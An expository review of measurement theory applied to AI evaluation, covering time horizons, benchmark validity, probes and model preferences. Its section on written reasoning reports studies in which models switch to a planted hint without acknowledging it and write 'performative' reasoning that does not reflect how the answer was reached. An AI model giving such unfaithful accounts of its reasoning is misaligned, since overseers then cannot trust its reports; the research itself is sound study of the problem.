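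The horizon also depends on which tasks are measured. METR's November update added open-ended work, such as designing new evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from the Epoch index with figures for real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The tasks and methods differ, so both sets of figures could be right, but an hour on one set of tasks clearly can't be treated as equal to an hour on another.

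### Acceleration

Claiming that progress has sped up means comparing two differences in capability, which requires an interval scale. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their index rose by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 units a year afterwards. They treat the result cautiously, partly because their method detected an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

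Lewis suggests that the acceleration could also come from a change in the tests. Around 2024, developers introduced models trained to reason at length, and benchmark designers published many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If the new tests separate models more sharply, steady progress could look faster. METR's tasks also shifted from short to long ones, so the acceleration in both measures may be a shared artefact. The slopes in Epoch's formula are meant to correct for sharper tests, but they can do so only if all the benchmarks share one curve.

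The problem arose again in November 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index called AECI had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) stresses METR's doubts about the cause, but the size of the acceleration also depends on the scale. An index that reads 100, 110 and 129 at equal intervals shows a 1.9-fold acceleration. Relabelling the last reading as 120 preserves the order but removes the acceleration. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the published evidence, since METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

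### Do questions keep their difficulty?

All these models treat difficulty as a fixed property of a question or benchmark. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (November 2026). They gave 102 language models 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages and fitted the Rasch model separately for each language. If translation changes which problems are hard, the test lacks measurement invariance, meaning that it relates to ability differently in different languages. It wouldn't matter if every problem became harder in Swahili by the same amount.

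Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.54 for the 11 rankings of difficulty. It is 1 for identical rankings and would be about 0.09 for 11 unrelated ones. The rank correlation was 0.72 between German and Russian but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. Some problems kept nearly the same rank in every language, while others moved across much of the list.

Discrimination, the question-level version of the slope in Epoch's formula, was much less stable, with a W of about 0.18, not far above chance. Separate halves of the models gave similar estimates within a language, so noise alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Translating a problem may turn it into a different problem, in which case its difficulty and slope describe only one wording for one group of models.

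The order of the AI models was more stable. When Dhar and colleagues used the Rasch model to select half of the mathematics problems, new AI models ranked almost the same on that half as on the full set, with a median correlation of 0.97. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the full set includes the half.

Other benchmarks change their questions on purpose. LiveCodeBench keeps adding programming problems so that models can't have seen them in training. Older models attempted 713 or 880 problems, and newer ones attempted 1,055. The Stanford AIMS Lab warns that ability estimates from different periods aren't comparable until someone links the scales. In tasks where a model acts over many steps, the difficulty of a later step can depend on what the model did earlier, so the task may have no single difficulty.

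### When an average misleads

If every model attempts every task, a simple average at least correctly describes performance on those tasks. If some results are missing, a model can get a high average because it wasn't tested on the hard tasks. Ranking a model that scores 90% on easy tasks above one that scores 70% on hard tasks may put the weaker model first.

Kang (2026), in *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure*, tested rankings by average score on simulated systems whose true abilities were known. With complete data, the ranking by average matched the true ranking exactly. In a simulation of security products where a third of the results were missing and a weak product faced only easy attacks, the correlation between the two rankings fell to 0.81. An item response model with slopes recovered the true order almost perfectly, which is expected because Kang generated the data from a model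 of that kind. The simulation therefore shows that missing results can distort a ranking by average, but not how well item response models correct real scores. Some real tables have far larger gaps, including the one Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled.

### The test nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have tested double cancellation, or the other axioms of conjoint measurement, directly on AI data. Models and tasks form the kind of table that the theory requires, but Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports only about eight runs for each model on each task. If the true success rate is 50%, an estimate from eight runs has a standard error of 18 percentage points, which is too large to rank cells with similar success rates. Distinguishing a 55% success rate from a 60% one takes roughly 800 runs per cell.

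The nearest thing to a test is a comparison of two versions of METR's formula in Nguyen and Fithian's paper. The original gives each AI its own β. The other, which METR had also tried, uses one β for all AIs, so the log-odds are a number for the AI minus a number for the length of the task, an additive structure like the Rasch model's. The additive version better predicted results left out of the fitting on all but one of 12 measures of accuracy.

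This is encouraging, but a model with fewer parameters often predicts better even when it is slightly wrong. Michell also showed that attributes that have only an order can fit additive models. Even if a direct test with enough runs found no violations, Lewis would object that the scale measures the tendency to answer those questions correctly, which may not be proportional to ability at mathematics or coding.

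### Sudden abilities

The choice of scale also matters for claims that AI models gain abilities suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which were present in larger models but not in smaller ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers.

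If a model must get all ten steps of a problem right and its errors are independent, its chance of success is its accuracy per step raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per step | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten are right | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 increases success only slightly in the second row, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 increases success from 0.35 to 0.90. Both rows put models in the same order, so if capability has only an order, neither row is the correct scale and "sudden" has no meaning. A real test can fail to show even the order, because a model with a per-step accuracy of 0.50 will probably get none of 100 problems right, the same score as a model with an accuracy of 0.30. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from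 the correct string, performance improved smoothly with model size.

The error rate per step also affects time horizons. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row, and at 99.5% it has the same chance of completing about 138. If longer tasks differ only in having more steps, halving the error rate doubles the horizon. But real models can notice and fix some mistakes, and *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes much of the growth in horizons to greater reliability and better recovery from errors.

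Some jumps remain even with a smoother metric. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) that on some tasks, models performed no better than chance until their training loss fell below a certain value, even when the metric was continuous. This claim depends only on the order of the scores, because no strictly increasing change of scale can turn equal scores into rising ones. But the test must have enough questions to show that the scores were equal.

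*Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) proposes a way to test whether a particular jump in scores could have been predicted from the smooth improvement before it. Researchers would score models of increasing size with both an all-or-nothing metric and a continuous one, then use the smaller models' continuous scores to predict the size at which the all-or-nothing score jumps.

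## How could anyone tell that a score or an internal signal measures reasoning?

A jump in scores is interesting only if the scores measure the ability in question. Perrier expects researchers to infer emergent abilities from many indicators, as psychologists do with intelligence. Reasoning is a good test case because so many researchers say they have measured it. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these benchmarks, 18.5% were about reasoning, 8.1% about alignment and 5.7% about writing code.

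People use "reasoning" for at least three measurands. Suppose a model reads that all of Ann's cousins are dentists and that Bob is Ann's cousin, and answers that Bob is a dentist. Some people may call this reasoning if the model also gets new problems of this sort right, by whatever method. Others may mean a process, in which the model derives the answer from the two premises instead of guessing or recalling it. Still others mean a disposition to draw the right conclusion even if the names, the wording or the number of premises changed.

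A score on new problems measures the first of these directly, but it is only indirect evidence of the process or the disposition. A model can get full marks by recalling a published solution, or no marks because it started from a false belief, even if it reasoned perfectly from there. A disposition also covers questions that nobody will ever ask, so a test can only sample it.

### Three accounts of validity

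In psychology, a score's construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading it as a measure of the named attribute. Psychologists have three main accounts of what that evidence should be, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares them for language models.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed the oldest account in 1955. They held that an attribute like reasoning gets its meaning from a "nomological network", a web of laws and correlations that connects it to other attributes and to things people can observe. On their account, a reasoning test is valid if its scores relate to other scores as the network predicts.

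Freiesleben takes a network for reasoning from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a leading theory of human abilities. In this theory, reasoning combines narrower tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 or judging a syllogism. People who reason well should also tend to have good working memory, but they need not have more emotional intelligence than others.

A researcher who adopts this account first specifies the network, then builds a test for each narrow task. The questions have to cover the task, independent tests of the same task have to agree, and the scores have to predict the outcomes people want to forecast with them. The researcher then averages the task scores into a reasoning score and checks its correlations with the other abilities.

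Some studies suggest that language models can score very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, which the theory developed for humans doesn't lead us to expect. Either a test is bad or the theory doesn't fit language models, and we can't tell which from the data. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because their designers have done so little to validate them. That is reasonable, but a researcher who keeps replacing benchmarks until the expected correlations appear has protected the theory from refutation. Michell made the same complaint about test designers who drop questions that don't fit.

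Samuel Messick and Michael Kane shifted attention from the attribute being measured to the conclusions people draw from a score. On their account, a company that wants a model to fill in tax forms needs an argument, with evidence for each step, that a model with a high score on the test will probably fill them in correctly. Messick also counted the ethical consequences of using the score as part of its validity.

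Denny Borsboom, who defended psychometrics against Michell, requires more than either of these accounts. In 2004 he and two colleagues wrote that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores.

Freiesleben prefers the network for two reasons. First, it's unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, and interpretability researchers have so far found mechanisms mostly for narrow things, such as addition or the location of Paris. Second, Messick and Kane offer little help in working out what "reasoning" means, and Kane accepts that theoretical attributes typically need a network. Networks should also be easier to build for AI than for people, because a model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired.

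The best argument for Borsboom's account is that a meaningless measure can fit a network. Among primary-school children, shoe size correlates with reading, vocabulary and arithmetic because all four increase with age. Shoe size therefore has many of the correlations that a reading test should have, but teaching a child to read doesn't make the child's feet grow. Borsboom concludes that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Freiesleben replies that a causal structure would produce correlations, so fitting the network is at least a necessary condition, and thereby concedes that it isn't sufficient.

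Kane's account is more useful when someone has to make a decision. The company with the tax forms can check the model's forms against an accountant's before anyone agrees on what reasoning is.

The account a researcher needs depends on what they want to measure. Kane's is enough for measuring success on a stated kind of problem. Freiesleben's network is a sensible starting point for an ability that people haven't yet defined. A claim about process, however, is a claim about causes, so it has to meet Borsboom's standard. Interpretability research has found little so far, which is a reason to doubt such claims rather than lower the standard.

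### Do reasoning tests agree with one another?

Many benchmark designers haven't done the work that any of these accounts requires. Bean and colleagues started from 46,114 conference papers, and 29 experts read the 445 that qualified. Of these papers, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of validity, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These figures are rough, since pairs of reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

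Their example of a hidden limit is the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME problems therefore doesn't predict how it would do on similar problems with large numbers.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked how benchmarks correlate. If reasoning benchmarks measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly (what psychologists call convergent evidence) and agree less with benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant evidence). The researchers ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, labelled each benchmark with a concept such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings.

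The reasoning benchmarks passed the convergent test because they ranked models similarly, but they failed the discriminant test because knowledge benchmarks ranked the models similarly too. The researchers then looked at answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted the Rasch model once with a single ability per AI model and once with a separate ability for each benchmark, and compared how well the two versions predicted held-out answers. They measured this by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one.

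| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Treating reasoning and knowledge as different abilities thus helped no more than doing the same for two reasoning benchmarks. The last row, which compares refusal and over-refusal benchmarks, shows that the method can find a difference. A model gains points on refusal benchmarks for turning down harmful requests and loses points on over-refusal benchmarks for turning down harmless ones.

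Among the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format also predicted agreement, about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between benchmarks that use a language model as judge and all the others, a shared concept no longer predicted agreement.

BBQ is labelled a bias benchmark, but it seems to measure reasoning instead. In one example, a model is told only that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy scores agreed more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

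None of this proves that reasoning and knowledge are one ability in language models. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and both abilities may increase with model size, just as children's feet and vocabulary both grow with age. Desai's team acknowledges that it didn't remove the effect of general ability.

### Taking out size

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to separate a model's size from its abilities, and both from measurement error. The statistical model has two parts:

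ability = w × log(number of parameters) + a remainder,

transformed score = L × abilities + error.

Here w is how strongly an ability depends on size, and L is how much each task draws on each ability. Kearns fitted this to the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 kinds of task from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logical deduction, sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted what size alone predicted, so size explains some, but not most, of the agreement between tasks.

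An ordinary factor analysis, which ignores size, produced one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared. In the new model, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size.

However, the new model both included size and stretched the scores with a logistic transformation. Kearns fitted another version that stretched the scores but ignored size, and its factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as before. So the stretching, not the correction for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Whether one general ability dominates these tasks therefore depends partly on the scale of the scores, and nobody has a measurement-based reason to choose one scale over another.

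The new model also predicted scores on left-out tasks with a smaller average error than a rival method (1.16 against 1.47), but a difference that large could easily be due to chance (p = 0.64). Kearns makes no causal claim for the model.

Kearns also warns against borrowing a theory of human abilities, which Freiesleben suggests. In 2024 Ilić and Gignac tried to sort the scores of 591 language models into abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory but couldn't get an acceptable fit. Freiesleben expects that the human network may need revision for language models, and this result suggests that the revision will have to start early.

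### Looking for reasoning inside

A model's activations might separate reasoning from knowledge even if its scores can't. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-14B on 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, one meant to require deduction, one induction, and one abduction (inference to the best explanation). A linear probe on the model's activations identified with 100% accuracy which kind of reasoning each question was meant to require.

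But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so the probe could have succeeded by detecting the benchmark. The researchers used regression to remove whatever could be predicted from the benchmark's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the reply. The probe's accuracy then fell to 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They conclude that the probe had detected only format.

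The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Suppose an activation averages 5 on the deductive questions, 3 on the inductive ones and 1 on the abductive ones. Removing what the benchmark's identity predicts means subtracting these averages, which leaves an average of 0 for all three. The difference disappears whether format or reasoning produced it, so a linear probe was bound to fail. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may remove genuine signal. They have shown that the original 100% isn't evidence of reasoning, because the experiment can't distinguish the effects of reasoning from those of format.

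The probe also read the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so it could detect how the model had represented the question, or perhaps a preparation for answering it, but not the reasoning that followed. A test of steering, which pushed activations from one kind of reasoning towards another, used at most 15 questions, too few to rule out a moderate effect. A fairer experiment would use the same question format and subject matter for all three kinds of inference, as the researchers recommend.

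A similar problem arises with sparse autoencoders. Text that contains reasoning also contains words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a feature that seems to track reasoning may only track those words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, set three conditions for a genuine reasoning feature. It has to be more active on reasoning than on other text, stay inactive on other text that contains the typical phrases, and stay active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

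For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, researchers took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this alone noticeably activated 45% to 90% of the features. For 248 of the remaining features, another language model tried to write non-reasoning text that activated the feature and to reword reasoning so that it no longer did. None of the 248 met all three conditions.

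A theorem in the paper offers one explanation. Training an autoencoder penalises every feature it uses, which favours a signal concentrated in one direction over an equally strong signal spread across many. Suppose the word "wait" adds 1 unit along one direction, and reasoning adds 0.1 along each of 100 others. The two signals have the same length, since √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. If the penalty subtracts 0.2 from each feature and sets anything smaller to zero, the "wait" signal falls to 0.8 and the reasoning signal falls to zero.

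The theorem also explains why these results don't show that the models lack an internal signal of reasoning. Ma and colleagues say that such a signal could be spread over many features or have a nonlinear form. The models also processed 64-token passages of reasoning that had already been written. A feature that responds to such passages may have little to do with what happens when a model works out its own answer.

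### Written reasoning

Many models now write out a chain of thought, a series of steps in ordinary language, before they answer. A model may reach its answer in some way other than the steps it writes. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three conditions. The written steps must be enough to determine the answer, they must include everything in the prompt that affected it, and changing them must change the answer.

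Researchers usually test the second condition by planting a hint. For example, they add a remark that a professor favours answer C, which is wrong, and check whether the model switches to C and whether its written steps mention the professor. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) collected 10,276 cases in which one of 12 models had switched to the hinted answer, and used three classifiers to judge whether the written steps acknowledged the hint.

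| Classifier | Steps judged faithful |
|---|---|
| Search for set phrases | 74.4% |
| The same search, then a panel of three language models | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | 69.7% |

The differences were largest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion. The panel method judged 97.3% of those cases faithful, and Claude judged 53.9%. The phrase search detects any mention of the hint, while Claude had to decide whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. A model that writes "the professor suggests C, but let me check" and then answers C has mentioned the hint without stating that it relied on the hint.

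The choice of classifier changed the order of the models. Qwen3.5-27B came first of 12 by the panel method and seventh by Claude's judgement. A faithfulness score therefore doesn't yet support an ordinal scale of models unless the researcher specifies the classifier. Young argues that the classifiers measure different things, which seems right. All three use only the text.

To find out whether the steps matter, researchers have to change them. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments that cut the reasoning short, paraphrased it or inserted mistakes, and concludes that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. According to the studies that *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews, written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to answer correctly.

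In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern when they compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from an unfinished chain of thought: using a probe on the model's activations, interrupting the model to make it answer, and having another language model read the text so far. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the first two methods revealed the final answer long before it could be predicted from the text. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved at similar rates for one of the two models studied.

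The study measured the mismatch between the probe and the reader by how much faster one's accuracy rose than the other's. A value near 0 means that both rose at about the same rate.

| Model | Recall questions | Graduate-level questions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

Harder questions only halved the mismatch for GPT-OSS. The result also depends on which probe is used. Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than chance. The successful probe combined information from the whole text so far.

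Boppana and colleagues call the extra text on easy questions "performative", meaning that the model is already confident of an answer but keeps writing as if it weren't. That is one explanation, but being able to predict an answer doesn't show that the model has settled on it. A teacher can often predict a pupil's answer before the pupil has thought about the question. Interrupting the model gives better evidence, because the model itself then produces the answer, though a person who guesses correctly under pressure may still have good reason to check. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also distinguishes a signal for the final answer from a signal for the words the model is about to write.

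One way to test whether a model has chosen its answer before it reasons is to try to change that choice. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for the final answer in the model's activations at the colon of "Let's think step by step:", before the reasoning begins, and steers the model along the direction it finds there. If steering at that point changes the answer and the written steps then support the new one, the steps probably justified the answer rather than produced it.

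Written reasoning is therefore a useful indicator only for problems that a model can't solve without it. Stronger models will presumably need it for fewer problems. Lindsey's report that Anthropic's newest models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning is consistent with this.

### What agreement would look like

A convincing case would start with a narrow measurand, such as drawing a two-step conclusion from premises that the model can't have memorised. A researcher could give the model invented facts, such as that every blicket is a wug, every wug is red, and this object is a blicket, and then ask what colour the object is.

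The behavioural evidence would come from giving models of similar size both inference questions like this one and plain recall questions, each in two formats. The pattern of correlations would then distinguish three explanations:

| Pair of tests | Reasoning is distinct | Format dominates | One general ability dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference in both formats | High | Low | High |
| Inference and recall, same format | Low | High | High |
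| Inference and recall, different formats | Low | Low | High |

The researcher would look inside the model for the intermediate conclusion that the object is a wug. A probe trained on one format should detect that conclusion in the other format while the model is working on the problem. The probe shouldn't detect it in an untrained network, or when the same words appear in a question that doesn't require the inference.

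The researcher would then replace the signal for "wug" with the signal for "dax", having told the model that every dax is blue. The answer should change to blue, the only answer that follows from the altered conclusion, and answers to recall questions should stay the same. A change to just any other answer wouldn't be enough, as an experiment on truth by Tiwari and colleagues illustrates. They instructed a model to give wrong answers, then removed 16 features, which changed 86 of its answers from "true" to "false" but only 4 from "false" to "true". The features influenced the output, but removing them didn't make the model more accurate.

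To meet Borsboom's criterion, the researcher would also have to link this mechanism to the scores. Models in which the intermediate signal is more reliable should score higher on new two-step problems, and weakening the signal in one model should lower its score on those problems without impairing recall.

Success would establish a measure of two-step deduction, which is much less than most people mean by reasoning. The researcher would have to repeat the work for induction, planning and longer proofs. If the same mechanism turned up each time, a single reasoning score could refer to that mechanism. If each kind of problem had its own mechanism, the score would resemble Eronen's questionnaire item on impaired concentration, which combines several states under one name.

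## Do a language model's preferences, beliefs and traits meet the conditions for measurement?

Mathematicians have proved representation theorems for preferences and degrees of belief, but not for reasoning. These theorems specify the patterns of choice that a researcher has to find before numbers can represent how strongly someone wants or expects something. "Preference" here means only a pattern in what someone chooses, so the theorems can apply to a language model whether or not it wants anything.

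### Utilities from lotteries

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem in 1947. It covers choices among lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one prize and a 70% chance of another. Write L ≽ M when someone likes lottery L at least as much as M, L ≻ M when they like it more, and L ~ M when they are indifferent. The lottery pL + (1 − p)N gives L with probability p and N otherwise. There are four axioms:

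- Completeness: for any two lotteries, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≻ M ≻ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some p between 0 and 1.
- Independence: L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for any N and any p above 0. Mixing the same thing into both lotteries never changes which is better.

The axioms hold if and only if the person ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u, which is the average of u weighted by probability. The function u can be replaced only by αu + β, with α positive, so utilities are on an interval scale.

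Rizza's recipe for drinks gave tea 1.5, water 1.25 and coffee 1, but the gaps between these numbers had no meaning. Lotteries can give them one. We can set u(tea) = 1 and u(coffee) = 0, then offer a drinker either water for certain or a lottery that gives tea with probability p and coffee otherwise. If the drinker is indifferent at p = 0.8, then u(water) = 0.8, and the step from coffee to water is worth four times the step from water to tea. Suppose the same method gives u(juice) = 0.3. An even chance of water or coffee has an expected utility of 0.4, so the axioms predict, before anyone has observed the choice, that the drinker will prefer it to juice for certain. If the drinker chooses the juice, at least one axiom is false of this person.

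### Do a model's choices form an order?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities in 23 language models. They described 500 possible outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the right to own property, and had the models choose between two at a time. If a model chose at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a cycle, in which it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, less than 1% of sets formed a cycle.

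Choices between guaranteed outcomes show only the order in which a model ranks them. To estimate the distances between outcomes, Mazeika and colleagues assumed that each outcome's utility varies from one choice to the next along a bell curve, so an outcome chosen 90% of the time is preferred to the alternative by more than one chosen 60% of the time. They then gave the models lotteries over the outcomes and compared each lottery's fitted utility with the average utility of its prizes. The difference shrank as models became more capable. This is better evidence for real distances than a good fit to the curve, because the fitting doesn't require the two numbers to agree.

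The most widely discussed result was a set of exchange rates in which GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Exchange rates require fewer assumptions than distances between utilities, because they depend only on where two utilities are equal, and no increasing change of scale can alter that. However, the researchers had to fit a curve between the numbers of lives they tested.

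The exchange rates change much more when the question changes. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) compared the same countries using two rating scales. On a four-point scale that forced a preference, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it chose "No preference" for every pair.

The neutral answers don't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because it may have learned to decline such comparisons. A researcher could test this by offering a choice between saving ten lives in one country and eleven in another. Anyone who values the lives equally should save the eleven. A model that still expressed no preference would be declining to compare, and its choices would violate completeness. Until someone runs that test, the forced answers could reflect either a real inequality or a habitual way of breaking ties.

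### An order that appears on averaging

Models also respond to the position of an option. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with this by showing each pair in both orders and combining the answers, so a model that always picks the first option counts as indifferent. Combining answers can also create an order that was never there. Suppose a model makes the same three comparisons in two settings:

| | Chooses A over B | Chooses B over C | Chooses A over C |
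|---|---|---|---|
| First setting | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Second setting | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

In the first setting, the majority choices form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. In the second, they form the reverse cycle. The averages, however, rank A first, B second and C third.

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse. The acts covered violations of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty and not causing physical harm. Six levels of severity and two presentation orders gave 12 sets of choices per model, or 60 in all. The majority choices fitted a single ranking in 36 sets. Only 8 passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.

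Even in the weaker result, the models' choices had a great deal of structure. Seven principles make 21 pairs, and if a coin flip decided each pair, the choices would form a ranking only about once in 416 attempts. But the structure didn't necessarily come from the moral content. If the principles always appear in a fixed sequence, a model that always picks the first option will produce a perfect ranking, which reverses when someone swaps the options. Swapping the options changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 cases. In one of these, Grok's ranking almost completely reversed, and physical harm fell from the worst violation to the second least bad.

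After averaging, four of the five models produced nearly the same ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. This ranking also resembled human answers. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Wasson and colleagues' test used the models' first token, without any written reasoning, so it may underrate models that reason first. The test also used acts chosen to be close in severity, whereas many of the 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* differ so much that they are easy to order.

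### Several orders in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) propose in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that a model's inconsistent choices come from several consistent rankings. They asked seven open models to compare jokes, potential victims of a runaway car, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model had one ranking plus the same random noise for every item, then whenever it usually picked A over B and B over C, it would pick A over C at least as often as it made either of those choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the researchers held the wording and the order of the options fixed.

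This does not by itself refute Mazeika and colleagues' method, because the method lets some outcomes have noisier utilities than others. Suppose A has an average utility of 2 with a standard deviation of 3, while B and C have averages of 1 and 0 with almost no noise. B then beats C nearly every time, but A beats C only about 75% of the time, so the rule fails even though the average utilities rank A above B and B above C. A cycle in the majority choices is stronger evidence against the method, because no set of average utilities with independent bell-curve noise can produce one. GPT-OSS 20B showed such a cycle when it chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete.

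A mixture of up to five rankings often predicted new choices better than one ranking did. For the runaway car, Gemma 4 31B needed only one. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed the equivalent of 4.9, which is so close to the limit of five that it may need more, or rankings may not be a good way to describe its choices. A mixture can also predict better than one ranking and still describe the choices poorly. Wasson and colleagues tested directly whether a mixture of rankings could produce the choice probabilities they observed, and it could in only 13 of their 60 sets.

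### Independence

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms and found that models satisfied them more often when they reasoned before answering. But the prompt for the independence test told the model to maximise its monetary gain. One question offered a choice between a 67% chance of $30 and a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. This tests whether a model can follow an instruction and do the arithmetic, but can't show whether the model's own preferences, if it has any, satisfy independence.

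A better test would leave the goal open, as the economist Maurice Allais did with people in 1953. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a lottery with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet many of them prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so people who satisfy independence would choose the safer option both times or the riskier option both times. This pattern still doesn't show which axiom is false. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that someone who can't fully compare the options could make the same choices without violating independence.

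Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested a different condition with a similar name, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. It requires that adding a third, plainly worse investment not change the relative odds of choosing the first two. Twelve models scored between 0.12 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. Their transitivity scores were much higher, from 0.86 to 1, after a correction for position. An interval scale needs both a stable ranking and stable strengths of preference, and for simple financial choices only the ranking was fairly stable.

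A utility function might also fit a model's answers without influencing anything else the model does. Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, and the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) used a harder test. It fitted utilities that predicted more than 85% of new choices, then told models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their work won a competition. If utilities worked as incentives, models would produce better work for outcomes they rank highly. The study reports a gap between the fitted utilities and the models' behaviour.

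### Degrees of belief

The theory of measuring belief resembles the theory of measuring rods' lengths. Someone judges which events are more likely than others, and the main axiom is a version of monotonicity. If C can't happen together with A or with B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C". If the judgments also meet some further conditions, each event can be assigned a probability so that the probabilities of incompatible events add up. Certainty always gets 1, which fixes the unit, so degrees of belief are on an absolute scale.

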